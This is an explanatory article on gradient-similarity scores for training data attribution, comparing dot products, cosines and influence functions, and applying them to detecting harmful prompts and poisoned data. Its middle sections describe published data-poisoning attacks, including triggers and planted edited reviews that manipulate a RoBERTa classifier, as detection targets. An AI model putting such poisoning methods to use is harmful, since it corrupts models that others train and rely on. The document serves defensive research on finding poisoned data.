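# What gradient similarity measures capture, and what this means for detecting unsafe prompts and training data

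## Per-example gradients and the scores built from them

Gradient similarity measures how alike two pieces of data are for a particular neural network by comparing the changes that training on each would make to the network. Two almost identical sentences can produce opposite changes if their correct continuations differ, and sentences don't need to share any words to produce nearly the same change. Researchers mainly use the measure to try to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output of a model, a task called training data attribution. Researchers who build safety tools also use it to flag harmful prompts and harmful training data.

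### Loss, parameters and the gradient of one example

A neural network computes its output from its input and a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, which measures how badly the network predicted an example. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so the loss is about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

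The per-example gradient is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the parameters. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient lowers the loss on that example fastest, and the gradient's length, or norm, is the rate of that decrease.

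Ordinary training averages the gradients of many examples and discards the individual ones. Keeping them takes a lot of space. In *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026), a single gradient took about 4.7 gigabytes for a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers therefore either compare gradients from only some of the model's layers or compress each gradient by random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix to give a much shorter vector while roughly preserving inner products.

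Computing a loss for a prompt requires a target text, which may be the prompt's own tokens, the answer the model gave, or an answer that somebody picked. The choice of target changes the gradient. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, computed the loss only on the completion's tokens when a query had a prompt and a completion. The target doesn't have to be correct. They also computed gradients for their model's wrong answers to find out where the errors came from.

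The first use of attribution here is tracing outputs. The query is the output or example whose sources someone wants to find, and the method ranks the training data by estimated contribution to it. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters, then ranked all 365 million of its training passages this way for several thousand factual statements.

To flag harm, a safety team starts with examples it knows to be harmful and looks for prompts or training data with similar gradients. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains why influence can reveal poisoned data, which an attacker plants in a training set, for instance to make a spam filter block a competitor's emails. Poisoned examples only work if they influence the model, so a search for abnormally influential examples should find them. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) compared the gradient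 of each new input with that of a training point to detect adversarial attacks.

### From one training step to the dot product and the cosine

Write θ for the parameters, g for the gradient of a training example and q for the gradient of the query. One step of gradient descent on the training example, with learning rate η, moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. If the step is small, the query's loss L changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

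L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η (q · g)

The dot-product similarity, q · g, is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. To first order, a training step on the example lowers the query's loss if q · g is positive, raises it if q · g is negative, and has no effect if q · g is zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, still explains gradient-based attribution this way.

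*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested the approximation on a small classifier of handwritten digits with 240,000 parameters. Across training steps and 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss from single steps had a correlation of 0.978. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) compared the dot products with the results of training finished models further, with and without particular examples. Agreement was sometimes high at first but decayed as the extra training continued. It was also much lower for an image classifier and a fine-tuned text model than for small networks on tabular data.

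The dot product of q and g equals |q| |g| cos(q, g), and cosine similarity keeps only the last factor. If every training example gets a step of the same length r, the step is −r g/|g|, and the query's loss falls by about r |q| cos(q, g). For a single query, |q| is the same for every candidate, so cosine similarity ranks examples by how much a step of fixed length would reduce the query's loss. The dot product instead ranks them by the effect of a step at a fixed learning rate, which moves the model further for examples with longer gradients.

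Gradient descent takes longer steps on longer gradients, so Wei and colleagues write that the first-order theory yields the dot product and does not support normalizing it. The argument for normalizing is that some gradients may be long for reasons unrelated to the query.

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) introduces a third normalization. Suppose a network is adjusted just enough to move its output on input A by a set amount. The similarity is how much its output on input B moves as a result. This equals the dot product divided by the squared length of A's gradient, so it changes when A and B are swapped. The paper then derives the plain dot product and the cosine as symmetric versions. The three measures differ in what they hold fixed, and none is the "true" similarity. The dot product fixes the learning rate, the cosine fixes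 the length of the step, and the third fixes the effect on A itself.

A detector's results depend on which gradient is normalized. Attribution compares many training examples with one query, so the query's gradient norm doesn't affect the ranking. A prompt detector compares many incoming prompts with a fixed reference, so differences in the prompts' gradient norms can change how they rank. *Gradient Similarity* splits the score for a fixed training point into two features of the new input, the norm of its gradient and the cosine between that gradient and the training point's.

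### TracIn, influence functions and curvature

A dot product at one moment describes one step, while a training example may come up many times over a run. Garima and colleagues began from an ideal quantity: the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used a given example. If each step uses just one example, these totals add up, over the whole training set, to exactly the fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. Computing them would mean replaying the run for every query, so the practical version of their method, TracIn, uses saved checkpoints:

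TracIn = Σₖ ηₖ (qₖ · gₖ)

Here k indexes the checkpoints, ηₖ is the learning rate around checkpoint k, and both gradients are computed from the model at that checkpoint. The formula can also score an example that was never in the training set. Garima and colleagues interpret this score as the effect the example would have had if the model had trained on it at those checkpoints, and a detector needs this interpretation to score new data. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam or a variant, which rescales each parameter's step, so the formula should change to match.

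An influence function estimates something else: how the query's loss would change if a training example had slightly less weight and the model settled into its new optimum. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. At a minimum of the training loss the gradients of all the examples balance out to zero. Reduce one example's weight by a small amount ε and an imbalance of εg appears. The parameters shift until balance returns, and how far they must go depends on the curvature of the training loss, which the Hessian matrix H of second derivatives describes. The shift is εH⁻¹g, so the query's loss rises by ε times

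qᵀ H⁻¹ g

A positive value means that the example supported the model's behaviour on the query. The inverse Hessian shrinks directions where the training loss curves steeply, because a small shift in those directions is enough to restore balance. If the Hessian H is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the dot product.

The derivation requires a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate both conditions. The standard fixes produce a usable matrix but move the estimate away from the effect of removing an example. H is also impractically large, with more than 10¹⁸ entries for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, so working methods substitute an approximation, often a covariance matrix of compressed gradients. Multiplying gradients by the inverse of such a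 matrix before comparing them is called preconditioning.

Preconditioning and normalization can be combined. Let S be the square root of H⁻¹. The influence score is then the dot product of Sq and Sg, and dividing it by the lengths of those two vectors gives the preconditioned cosine, cos(Sq, Sg). Near a minimum, shifting the parameters by H⁻¹g raises the total training loss by about half the squared length of Sg. Dividing by the length of Sg therefore compares examples as if each one's step raised the training loss by the same amount. Chang and colleagues similarly describe the score as finding the examples that most change the query's loss under a limit on the change in overall loss.

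The TrackStar method is a good example of a modern score. It divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size, which the optimizer recorded during training. It then projects the result down to 65,536 dimensions, multiplies it by the inverse square root of a matrix that combines training and query gradients, and scales every vector to unit length. The index for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

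### What a gradient contains

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers. A linear layer takes an activation a, the vector the model has computed so far for a token, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W to give an output Wa. The error signal e is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is the outer product e aᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of e times the j-th entry of a.

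Now compare two tokens, the second with error e′ and activation a′. Garima and colleagues show in an appendix that the dot product of the two gradient matrices factors:

(e aᵀ) · (e′ a′ᵀ) = (e · e′)(a · a′)

Gradient similarity in a linear layer is thus error similarity times activation similarity. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces one dot product of nearly 17 million terms with two of 4,096. It also shows how comparing gradients differs from comparing activations. Suppose a model is given two copies of the same yes-or-no question, one with the target "yes" and one with the target "no", and gives each answer a probability of one half. The activations at the final layer are identical and have a cosine of 1, but the errors are exactly opposed, so the gradients have a cosine of −1.

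Over a passage, the gradient of the layer is the sum of the outer products for all its tokens. The dot product between two passages is then a sum over every pair of tokens, one from each:

Σₛ Σₜ (eₛ · e′ₜ)(aₛ · a′ₜ)

A query of 10 tokens and a passage of 500 give 5,000 such terms in each linear layer, and the layers' totals are then added together, so weak but repeated agreement can produce a high score. Chang and colleagues suspect that this explains some of TrackStar's poor results. When they traced their model's incorrect answer that the word "Présent" is English, the third-ranked passage was a website notice repeating that an entry was available only in English and a few other languages. Summing also discards information. Charpiat and colleagues observe that when a network reuses its parameters across positions, two inputs can have similar gradients without matching position by position,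 because only the weighted sums have to agree.

Charpiat and colleagues regard the factor e as a defect because it brings the training target into the comparison. If the labels are noisy, the errors left at the end of training point in random directions, which adds randomness to any similarity built on them. They therefore differentiate the network's output instead of its loss. Their measure captures which inputs the network treats as interchangeable, regardless of the training targets. But attribution needs the label, because an example's effect on a model depends on it. Chang and colleagues compared the gradients of several functions and found that the loss worked best for tracing facts.

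### Why confident answers have short gradients

The final layer of a classifier or language model produces a raw score for each option, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With the usual logarithmic loss, the error signal at each raw score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for all the others.

With two options, the error is (−0.01, 0.01) when the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, and (−0.99, 0.99) when that probability is 0.01. The second error is 99 times as long. When the activations have similar lengths, the gradients of the final layer differ by the same factor. Earlier layers receive this error after further multiplications, so a very small error usually remains small there.

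Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a low-loss penalty, in which examples that the model predicts confidently have small gradients and so appear uninfluential under any score that does not normalize the gradients. Gradient norms can differ by several orders of magnitude across a training set. The penalty can be a problem for attribution, since the model may be confident about an example because it learned that example well. Chang and colleagues raise this possibility for common facts, which a model learns early and which produce little gradient at the final checkpoint. TracIn partly compensates by including earlier checkpoints.

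At the other extreme, outlier gradients are far larger than most and often come from mislabelled, atypical or badly predicted examples. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of a set of small photographs, then ranked each example by its TracIn score with itself, which at a single checkpoint is the squared gradient norm times the learning rate. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The norm is therefore informative about the example itself, but not about its relation to any query. When the same researchers looked for examples behind particular predictions, they first removed the misclassified training examples, which came up as strong influences on many different queries. *RelatIF* (2020) reports the same tendency for influence functions, whose top examples were often atypical or misclassified and otherwise unrelated to the test case.

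### A worked example

An example with two parameters shows how the scores can differ. The query's gradient is (1, 0). Candidate A's gradient is (0.10, 0.02), which is short and almost parallel to the query's. Candidate B's gradient is (2, 10), which points in a very different direction from the query's. It is 100 times as long as A's, roughly the ratio between the two softmax errors above.

For the scores that use curvature, let the Hessian be diagonal with entries 1 and 100, so the training loss has 100 times as much curvature along the second parameter as along the first.

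| Score | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.10 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Influence function | 0.10 | 2 |
| Preconditioned cosine | 1.00 | 0.89 |

B's dot product is twenty times A's, but A has the higher cosine. Both results are correct. At the same learning rate, a training step on B would lower the query's loss more than a step on A (as long as the step is small enough for the approximation to hold), but it would mostly change a parameter that is irrelevant to the query.

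The inverse Hessian divides B's second entry by 100. The query's gradient is zero in that position, so B's influence score stays at 2, and curvature weighting alone doesn't correct for B's size. The preconditioned cosine uses the square root of the inverse Hessian, which divides the second entry by 10 and turns B into (2, 1). B's cosine with the query rises from 0.20 to 0.89, only slightly below A's. Curvature weighting changes how much each direction counts, and normalization then removes the effect of the remaining length, so an experiment that changes both at once cannot show which of them helped.

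Even "normalized influence" is ambiguous. *RelatIF* defines relative influence as the influence score divided by the length of the parameter shift H⁻¹g, which gives B more than 0.99 in this example. Hammoudeh and Lowd also describe a version that divides by the length of the raw gradient, which leaves B at 0.20.

### Retrieval tests and retraining tests

Researchers can check a score with a retrieval test, in which they decide in advance which examples should rank high and count how often they do. Hinterleitner and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 988 training examples, then checked whether the cosine between full gradients could pick out each original from among five candidates with similar wording. It succeeded 99.3% of the time. When they replaced the paraphrased response with one that the model under study had written, accuracy dropped to 21.8%, against 20% for guessing. They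 regard success on such a test as a necessary condition, because a method that cannot match a text with its paraphrase has little chance of finding subtler sources.

Detectors of harmful data face the same kind of test, with "harmful" as the known answer, and the usual measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful examples that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUPRC summarizes this trade-off in one number. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of harmful examples in the data. AUPRC is useful when harmful examples are rare, because even a low rate of false alarms can then greatly reduce precision. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 examples are harmful and a detector flags 1,000, including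 all 100. It has wrongly flagged only 9% of the harmless data, but its precision is just 10%.

A retraining test checks cause and effect. Researchers remove or edit the examples that a method ranks highest, train the model again, and measure whether the behaviour changes. This is much closer to what attribution methods are meant to estimate, but retraining a large model usually takes too much compute. Tests that need less compute start from the finished model. Chang and colleagues took one additional training step on each retrieved passage and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

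The two kinds of test gave opposite rankings of the methods on their task. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the ones that state a given fact, and scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct sentence always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. BM25, a keyword search that doesn't use the model, scored 0.592 and TrackStar scored 0.365. But a training step on BM25's sentences raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.41% on average, compared with 0.90% for TrackStar's. Even the sentences that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

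This comparison somewhat favors gradient scores, because it measures the effect of one training step from the finished model, which is what those scores approximate. It doesn't measure how the model would have turned out without the passage. Wei and colleagues distinguish an example's contribution to the model, measured by retraining from scratch, from the finished model's sensitivity to the example, measured by further training. Someone who has only the final model, as most users of open models do, can measure only sensitivity.

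Still, better scores would not remove every cause of the disagreement. A passage can support an answer without stating it. For a question about Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema's native language, TrackStar's top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Duplicates are another cause. If a training set contains several copies of a text, deleting one changes almost nothing, as Garima and colleagues note, although the copies together may be responsible for the behaviour. Each copy would count as a success in a retrieval test but as a failure in a test that removes one copy at a time.

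Sindlinger and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained small language models twice, once on the full corpus and once without the sentences that show a chosen property, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. They then tested whether gradient scores could find the removed sentences. Removing sentences that contain certain negative polarity items (words like "anymore" that normally need a negation) cut accuracy on that construction from 86% to 54% in their largest model. For facts, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities, and many that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell by less than four points, from 18.8% in one corpus and 20.5% in another. The models could still answer correctly on most of the facts they had learned, even without the sentences that a retrieval test would have marked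 as the right answer.

For safety work, a high AUPRC against human labels therefore shows that a detector finds data people consider harmful. A retraining test is needed to establish whether those examples made the model behave badly and whether removing them would stop the bad behavior.

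## The case for comparing direction only

The main argument for cosine similarity is that a dot product often ranks training examples almost entirely by the length of their gradients rather than by their relation to the query. Someone tracing a model's outputs to its training data would then see the same few outliers whatever the output was. A detector of harmful data could flag text for being long, odd or badly predicted. Dividing by the norms removes the effect of gradient length, and this improved the rankings in experiments on image classifiers, poisoned data and language models.

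### Three tests on classifiers

The early evidence comes from small classifiers. *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared 14 similarity measures to find a good way of explaining a classifier's decision by showing the user a similar training example. Nine of the measures used inputs or activations, and five used gradients. The comparison covered six datasets of images, text and tables, and 13 models ranging from logistic regression to an image network with 2.2 million parameters.

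Each measure faced three tests:

- The model randomization test ranks the training examples for a query twice, once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialized one. If the two rankings are alike, the measure ignores what the model has learned.
- The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the label that the model predicted for the query.
- The identical subclass test merges the original classes at random into two new ones and trains a model to tell those two apart. The top-ranked example should still come from the query's original class. If cats and frogs are both in the new class A, a picture of a cat should retrieve another cat.

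Hanawa and colleagues describe these as minimal requirements. A measure that fails them is unsuitable for explanations, but passing them does not guarantee that the examples it selects caused the prediction. The scores below are the share of queries that passed, averaged over models.

| Measure | Identical class | Identical subclass | Randomization test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 | Passed |
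| Gradient dot product | 0.701 | 0.403 | Passed |
| Influence function | 0.372 | 0.309 | Passed |
| Relative influence function | 0.779 | 0.659 | Passed |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 | Passed |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | 0.871 | 0.738 | Failed |

To find out why the dot product and the influence function did so badly, Hanawa and colleagues looked at the norms of the examples that each measure selected. Very long gradients were rare, yet these two measures selected only examples that had them, often the same ones for queries from different classes. A long enough gradient can beat a much better match, as in the worked example of the previous section. Example j outranks example i, however well i matches the query, whenever

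|gᵢ| < |gⱼ| cos(q, gⱼ)

Normalizing usually fixed the problem. The Fisher kernel, a relative of the influence function that uses a different curvature matrix, scored 0.20 on the identical class test for a small image network trained on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Normalizing raised its score to 0.93. On a network that sorted news articles, normalizing raised the influence function's score from 0.24 to 1.00. But on the CIFAR10 network, the influence function only went from 0.10 to 0.12, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The plain gradient cosine scored 0.99 on the same network, so the fault there must lie in the curvature weighting, which had changed the gradients' directions in a way that normalizing can't correct.

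### How much of the result comes from the labels

The near-perfect class score is less impressive than it looks. As the previous section explained, the gradient of a linear layer is the product of an error signal and an activation. Hanawa and colleagues work this out for logistic regression, where the activation is simply the input x:

cos(g, g′) = cos(e, e′) cos(x, x′)

In the error e, the entry for the example's own label is zero or negative, and all the other entries are zero or positive. The cosine between the errors of two examples is therefore never negative when they have the same label, but it can be when their labels differ. With only two classes, the errors point in either exactly the same direction or exactly opposite directions.

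This factorization implies that the identical class test favors gradients, because the gradient contains the training example's label through the error and the activation does not. This is an inference, but the published scores support it. One logistic regression classified only 35% of CIFAR10 images correctly, yet gradient cosine scored 1.00 on its predictions. The cosine of the raw images scored 0.26. An activation measure could also score 1 if researchers restricted its search to examples with the predicted label.

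The subclass test is harder to pass this way, because the label only narrows the search to one of the two merged classes. The cosine of the errors alone scored around chance. Gradient cosine has a small lead over the cosine of all hidden layers (activation cosine), 0.753 to 0.738, but the lead depends on which models are averaged. The gradient score covers all 13 models, while the activation score covers only the seven neural networks, because logistic regression has no hidden layers. Over those seven networks, the published scores average about 0.72 for gradient cosine and 0.74 for activation cosine. On the largest network, gradient cosine scored 0.54 and activation cosine 0.71.

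On the six logistic regressions, gradient cosine averaged 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the cosine of the inputs. This gain must also come from the labels, because with two classes, and ignoring the bias terms, gradient cosine is the cosine of the inputs multiplied by 1 or −1 depending on the labels.

The activation measure failed the randomization test. On handwritten digits, its rankings before and after training had a correlation of 0.78, so most of what it measured was there before the network learned anything. But on the largest network, where it beat gradient cosine, the correlation was only 0.02.

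The dot product uses the same gradients as the cosine and contains the same label information, yet it scored 0.403 on the subclass test, while the cosine scored 0.753. The experiments are therefore good evidence for normalizing gradients, but much weaker evidence for preferring gradients to activations.

### Limiting how far an example can move the model

Normalization can also follow from the question a method is meant to answer. An ordinary influence function measures only the effect on the query's loss and puts no limit on how far an example may move the model's parameters. An outlier moves them a long way, so it is likely to affect the query's prediction along with many others. *RelatIF* limits how far the parameters may move, then looks for the example that could change the query's loss most within that limit.

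Changing an example's weight by ε moves the parameters by a distance of ε|H⁻¹g| and changes the query's loss by ε(qᵀH⁻¹g), ignoring signs. With a budget of δ, the largest allowed ε is δ/|H⁻¹g|. The largest possible change in the query's loss is then

δ |qᵀH⁻¹g| / |H⁻¹g|

Since δ is the same for every example, it doesn't affect the ranking, so examples are ranked by their influence score divided by the length of the parameter shift. A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of how far its parameters move. This gives the preconditioned cosine, which is the "relative influence function" that Hanawa and colleagues tested.

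The limit makes the selected examples much more varied. For 10,000 CIFAR10 test images, ordinary influence functions selected only 2,279 different training images as the most influential. On average, the model gave these images' correct labels a probability of 0.43. The first version of relative influence selected 8,264 different images, with an average probability of 0.92. In a network that predicts the language of a surname, the top examples for the Russian name Vasyukov under ordinary influence were Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai. Under relative influence, they were names like Gasyukov and Tsarakov, all ending in "kov".

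More plausible examples aren't necessarily more influential, so *RelatIF* also includes a retraining test. For each of 100 handwritten digits, the researchers removed the top-ranked training example and retrained a logistic regression. Removing the example ranked highest by ordinary influence changed the loss on the digit by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The effect was perhaps a fifth smaller for relative influence than for ordinary influence, a difference within the margin of error, but the parameters moved only about a tenth as far, so the removal had much smaller side effects.

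Comparing direction only is a good choice for explaining a prediction, where a user wants to know which training examples are specific to it. It is not clearly a good choice for someone who wants to know which single example's removal would change the prediction most. *RelatIF* acknowledges that a data scientist working with flawed data may want to see both kinds of example.

### Poisoned examples with short gradients

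Because of the low-loss penalty, examples that the model has learned well rank too low. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) shows that this penalty can hide an attack almost completely.

In one experiment, researchers trained 30 image networks to tell frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 CIFAR10 photographs plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros did little better than chance on new zeros, misclassifying 47.5%. Networks trained with the zeros classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 examples were clearly responsible. Given a new zero as the query, the standard scores should have ranked those 150 examples highest. None of the four scores they tried did so consistently, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

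The zeros were easy to learn because they look alike and have the same label, so training on some of them also lowers the loss on the others. Their losses fell to several orders of magnitude below those of many photographs, and their gradients shrank too. After the researchers normalized the gradients, the five top-ranked examples were consistently zeros, and the AUPRC for finding the zeros rose by a factor of up to 25.

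Their best score, gradient aggregated similarity or GAS, is TracIn with each dot product replaced by a cosine:

GAS = Σₖ ηₖ cos(qₖ, gₖ)

The length of the query's gradient doesn't affect the ranking at a single checkpoint, but when scores are summed over several, checkpoints where that gradient is longer count for more. Normalizing the query's gradient as well prevents one checkpoint from dominating the sum.

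Hammoudeh and Lowd then tried to find the poisoned examples in published attacks, using each attack's target as the query. In the speech attack, a burst of white noise makes a network mistake one spoken digit for the next. The image attacks use altered pixels or added noise as the trigger. The text attack plants 50 edited film reviews among more than 67,000 to change how RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, classifies one review. The table shows their AUPRC results, averaged over the versions of each attack.

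| Attack | Poisoned examples | GAS | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 21 to 28 per digit | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Image | 150 of 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Text | 50 of about 67,400 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

GAS and TracIn use the same checkpoints and gradients here, so normalization explains the whole difference between their columns. In the speech data, some clean examples had far longer gradients than any poisoned example, and no threshold on length would have separated the two groups.

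Dividing the whole gradient by its norm can still let a few layers dominate the comparison. In an image network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's norm. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also tested a version that normalizes each layer separately, which raised the average for the image attacks from 0.91 to 0.95.

Cosine scores are unusually well suited to detecting these attacks. Each attack uses a group of similar examples that reduce one another's losses, which leaves them with short gradients. Mislabelled examples, by contrast, have unusually long gradients, which let Garima and colleagues find wrong labels by gradient norm alone. Bad data can therefore have long or short gradients, depending on what is wrong with it.

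A retraining test without any attack also supports normalizing. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose test images that retrained networks misclassified 10% to 20% of the time. For each test image, they removed the training images that each score ranked highest, then trained 20 new networks. Removing the images chosen by a normalized score raised the error rate, on average, at least as much as removing those chosen by its unnormalized version, whatever share of the data they removed. The unnormalized score was slightly ahead in the *RelatIF* test, but that test removed only one example at a time, which would favor a score that picks out individual outliers.

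Hammoudeh and Lowd write that length does matter, since large gradients have large influences on a model, but that the approximations behind the standard scores exaggerate this so much that smaller gradients hardly count.

### Long and short texts

A further problem with language models is that the length of a gradient depends on the length of the text. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) ran into this in *LESS* while choosing data for instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Their method starts with a few examples of a skill, such as answering questions about a passage, and searches a pool of about 270,000 training examples for the ones most likely to teach it.

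LESS first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and saves four checkpoints. It trains only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen model, so each gradient has less than 2% as many entries as the model has parameters. At every checkpoint, it computes the step the Adam optimizer would take on each candidate and compresses it to 8,192 numbers. It also averages the gradients of the examples that show the skill. A candidate's score is the cosine between its step and this average, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints. If the skill has several subtasks, LESS uses the candidate's highest score among them. The highest-scoring 5% of candidates become the training set.

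Xia and colleagues use a cosine because their loss is an average over the answer's tokens. The gradients of different tokens partly cancel when averaged, so long answers tend to have short gradients. The Adam steps shrink with length in the same way. As a simple model, they suppose each token's gradient is a direction shared by the whole text plus independent noise, which averages out as the text gets longer. They doubt that the noise is really independent, since the tokens of a text are related.

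They tested the choice by training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the data that each version selected. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (finding answers in passages in nine languages) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). Each cell gives the benchmark score and then the average length of the selected data.

| Benchmark | Random 5% | Dot product | Cosine |
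|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

On two of the three benchmarks, choosing training data by dot product was slightly worse than choosing at random. Cosine was three to four points better than the dot product on all three. These scores come from models trained on the selected data, so they are better evidence than a retrieval test. Cosine still chose very short examples for MMLU, which may have more to do with that benchmark's single-letter answers than with gradient length.

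Xia and colleagues argue that the result comes from selecting whole examples, not from a failure of the influence formula. Some tokens in a text help with the skill and others don't, so following the theory faithfully would mean selecting individual tokens. That would take too much computation, so LESS accepts or rejects whole examples and uses the cosine to cope with the consequences.

TrackStar has the opposite problem because Chang and colleagues add up the token gradients instead of averaging them. Long passages therefore tend to have the longest gradients, and an unnormalized score often retrieves long, irrelevant passages. The sum and the average of a text's token gradients differ only by a factor equal to the number of tokens, so choosing one over the other can make the same text look influential or negligible under a dot product but doesn't change its cosine with the query.

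Chang and colleagues measured how much each part of TrackStar contributes. When they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with raw dot products, the mean reciprocal rank of the first sentence that states the fact was 0.064. Normalizing the gradients to unit length raised it to 0.266, and adding the corrections for curvature and the optimizer raised it to 0.365. Normalization mattered even more in the search of all 365 million training passages, which vary much more in length, where it raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252.

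Their test with one extra training step is more informative. It doesn't limit the step's size or side effects, so by the first-order argument the dot product should do well. Yet normalization raised the average gain in the correct answer's probability from 0.35% to 0.65% on the Wikipedia sentences, and from 0.04% to 1.95% on the training passages. Chang and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that normalization helps here at all, and conclude that it removes noise from the scores.

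There are two other possible reasons. Long gradients produce long steps, for which the first-order approximation is least reliable. Many training recipes for language models also cap the length of the gradient before each step. If this recipe did, the longest gradients would all have produced steps of similar size, and ranking by cosine is right when steps are equal in length.

The number of candidates also matters. TRAK, an earlier gradient method that does not scale gradients to unit length, reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when picking the right sentences from about 300 candidates per query, but 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute this drop largely to the missing normalization and to the function whose gradients TRAK compares. A larger pool contains more extreme outliers, so a score that works on a small benchmark can fail on a real training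 set. Even with normalization, some passages that merely resembled the question template still ranked high for many queries.

Recent work still uses cosine. Hinterleitner and colleagues used it in 2026 to match training examples with their paraphrases. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use it to find which region of a training image affected a prediction, by measuring how the cosine score changes with each pixel. They chose cosine because it takes less computation than an influence function, which needs an inverse Hessian, and because it did best on the three tests by Hanawa and colleagues. But the dot product takes just as little computation as cosine, and the three tests check whether an explanation looks sensible to people. None of them removes an example and retrains the model.

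## The case for keeping gradient size

The argument for unnormalized scores is that training doesn't normalize gradients. Gradient descent moves a model further for a long gradient than for a short one, so a score that ignores length leaves out part of an example's effect on the model. Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate this with a standard example from robust statistics. The data lie along the line y = 2x, except for one point at x = 5 and y = 1.2. That point tilts the least-squares line so far that it fits all the data badly.

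If the slope is the only parameter, the outlier's squared error has a derivative of 88 at the correct slope of 2, while the derivatives of the other points are close to zero. The outlier's large gradient correctly indicates its large effect on the fit. Statisticians dealt with such points by designing losses that limit any one point's influence, which changes the fitted line. Normalizing an attribution score doesn't change the line and hides which point shifted it.

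### Scores that add up

Models train on batches of examples, and a gradient descent step follows the average of their gradients. To first order, a step on a batch of B examples therefore lowers the query's loss by

(η/B) Σᵢ (q · gᵢ)

Each example's share of the batch's effect is its gradient's dot product with the query's gradient, times η/B. Because some of these dot products are negative, they can separate the examples that helped from the ones that hurt. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the simpler method of dividing the batch's effect equally among its members could not do this.

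The shares are also in units of loss, so they can be added. In the worked example from the first section, with a learning rate of 0.01, a step on candidate A lowers the query's loss by 0.001 and a step on candidate B lowers it by 0.02. A step on the sum of their gradients lowers it by 0.021, which for a language model makes the target text about 2% more probable. The two cosines, 0.98 and 0.20, add up to 1.18, which has no meaning. The cosine of the combined gradient is 0.21, which can't be calculated from the two cosines alone.

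Gradient size matters for decisions about groups of examples, such as whether to drop a data source. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. Ten examples in the source have gradients of length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query, and an eleventh has length 10 and a cosine of −0.1. The cosines add up to 8.9, so the source looks helpful. But the dot products add up to −0.91, so a small training step on the whole source would raise the query's loss.

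A group's dot product is the sum of its members' dot products, but the examples' true effects may not add up this way. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that summed influence estimates tend to underestimate the effect of removing a whole group of related examples, because when only one is removed, the remaining members make up for its loss. The sums still rank groups fairly well.

### How closely training follows gradient size

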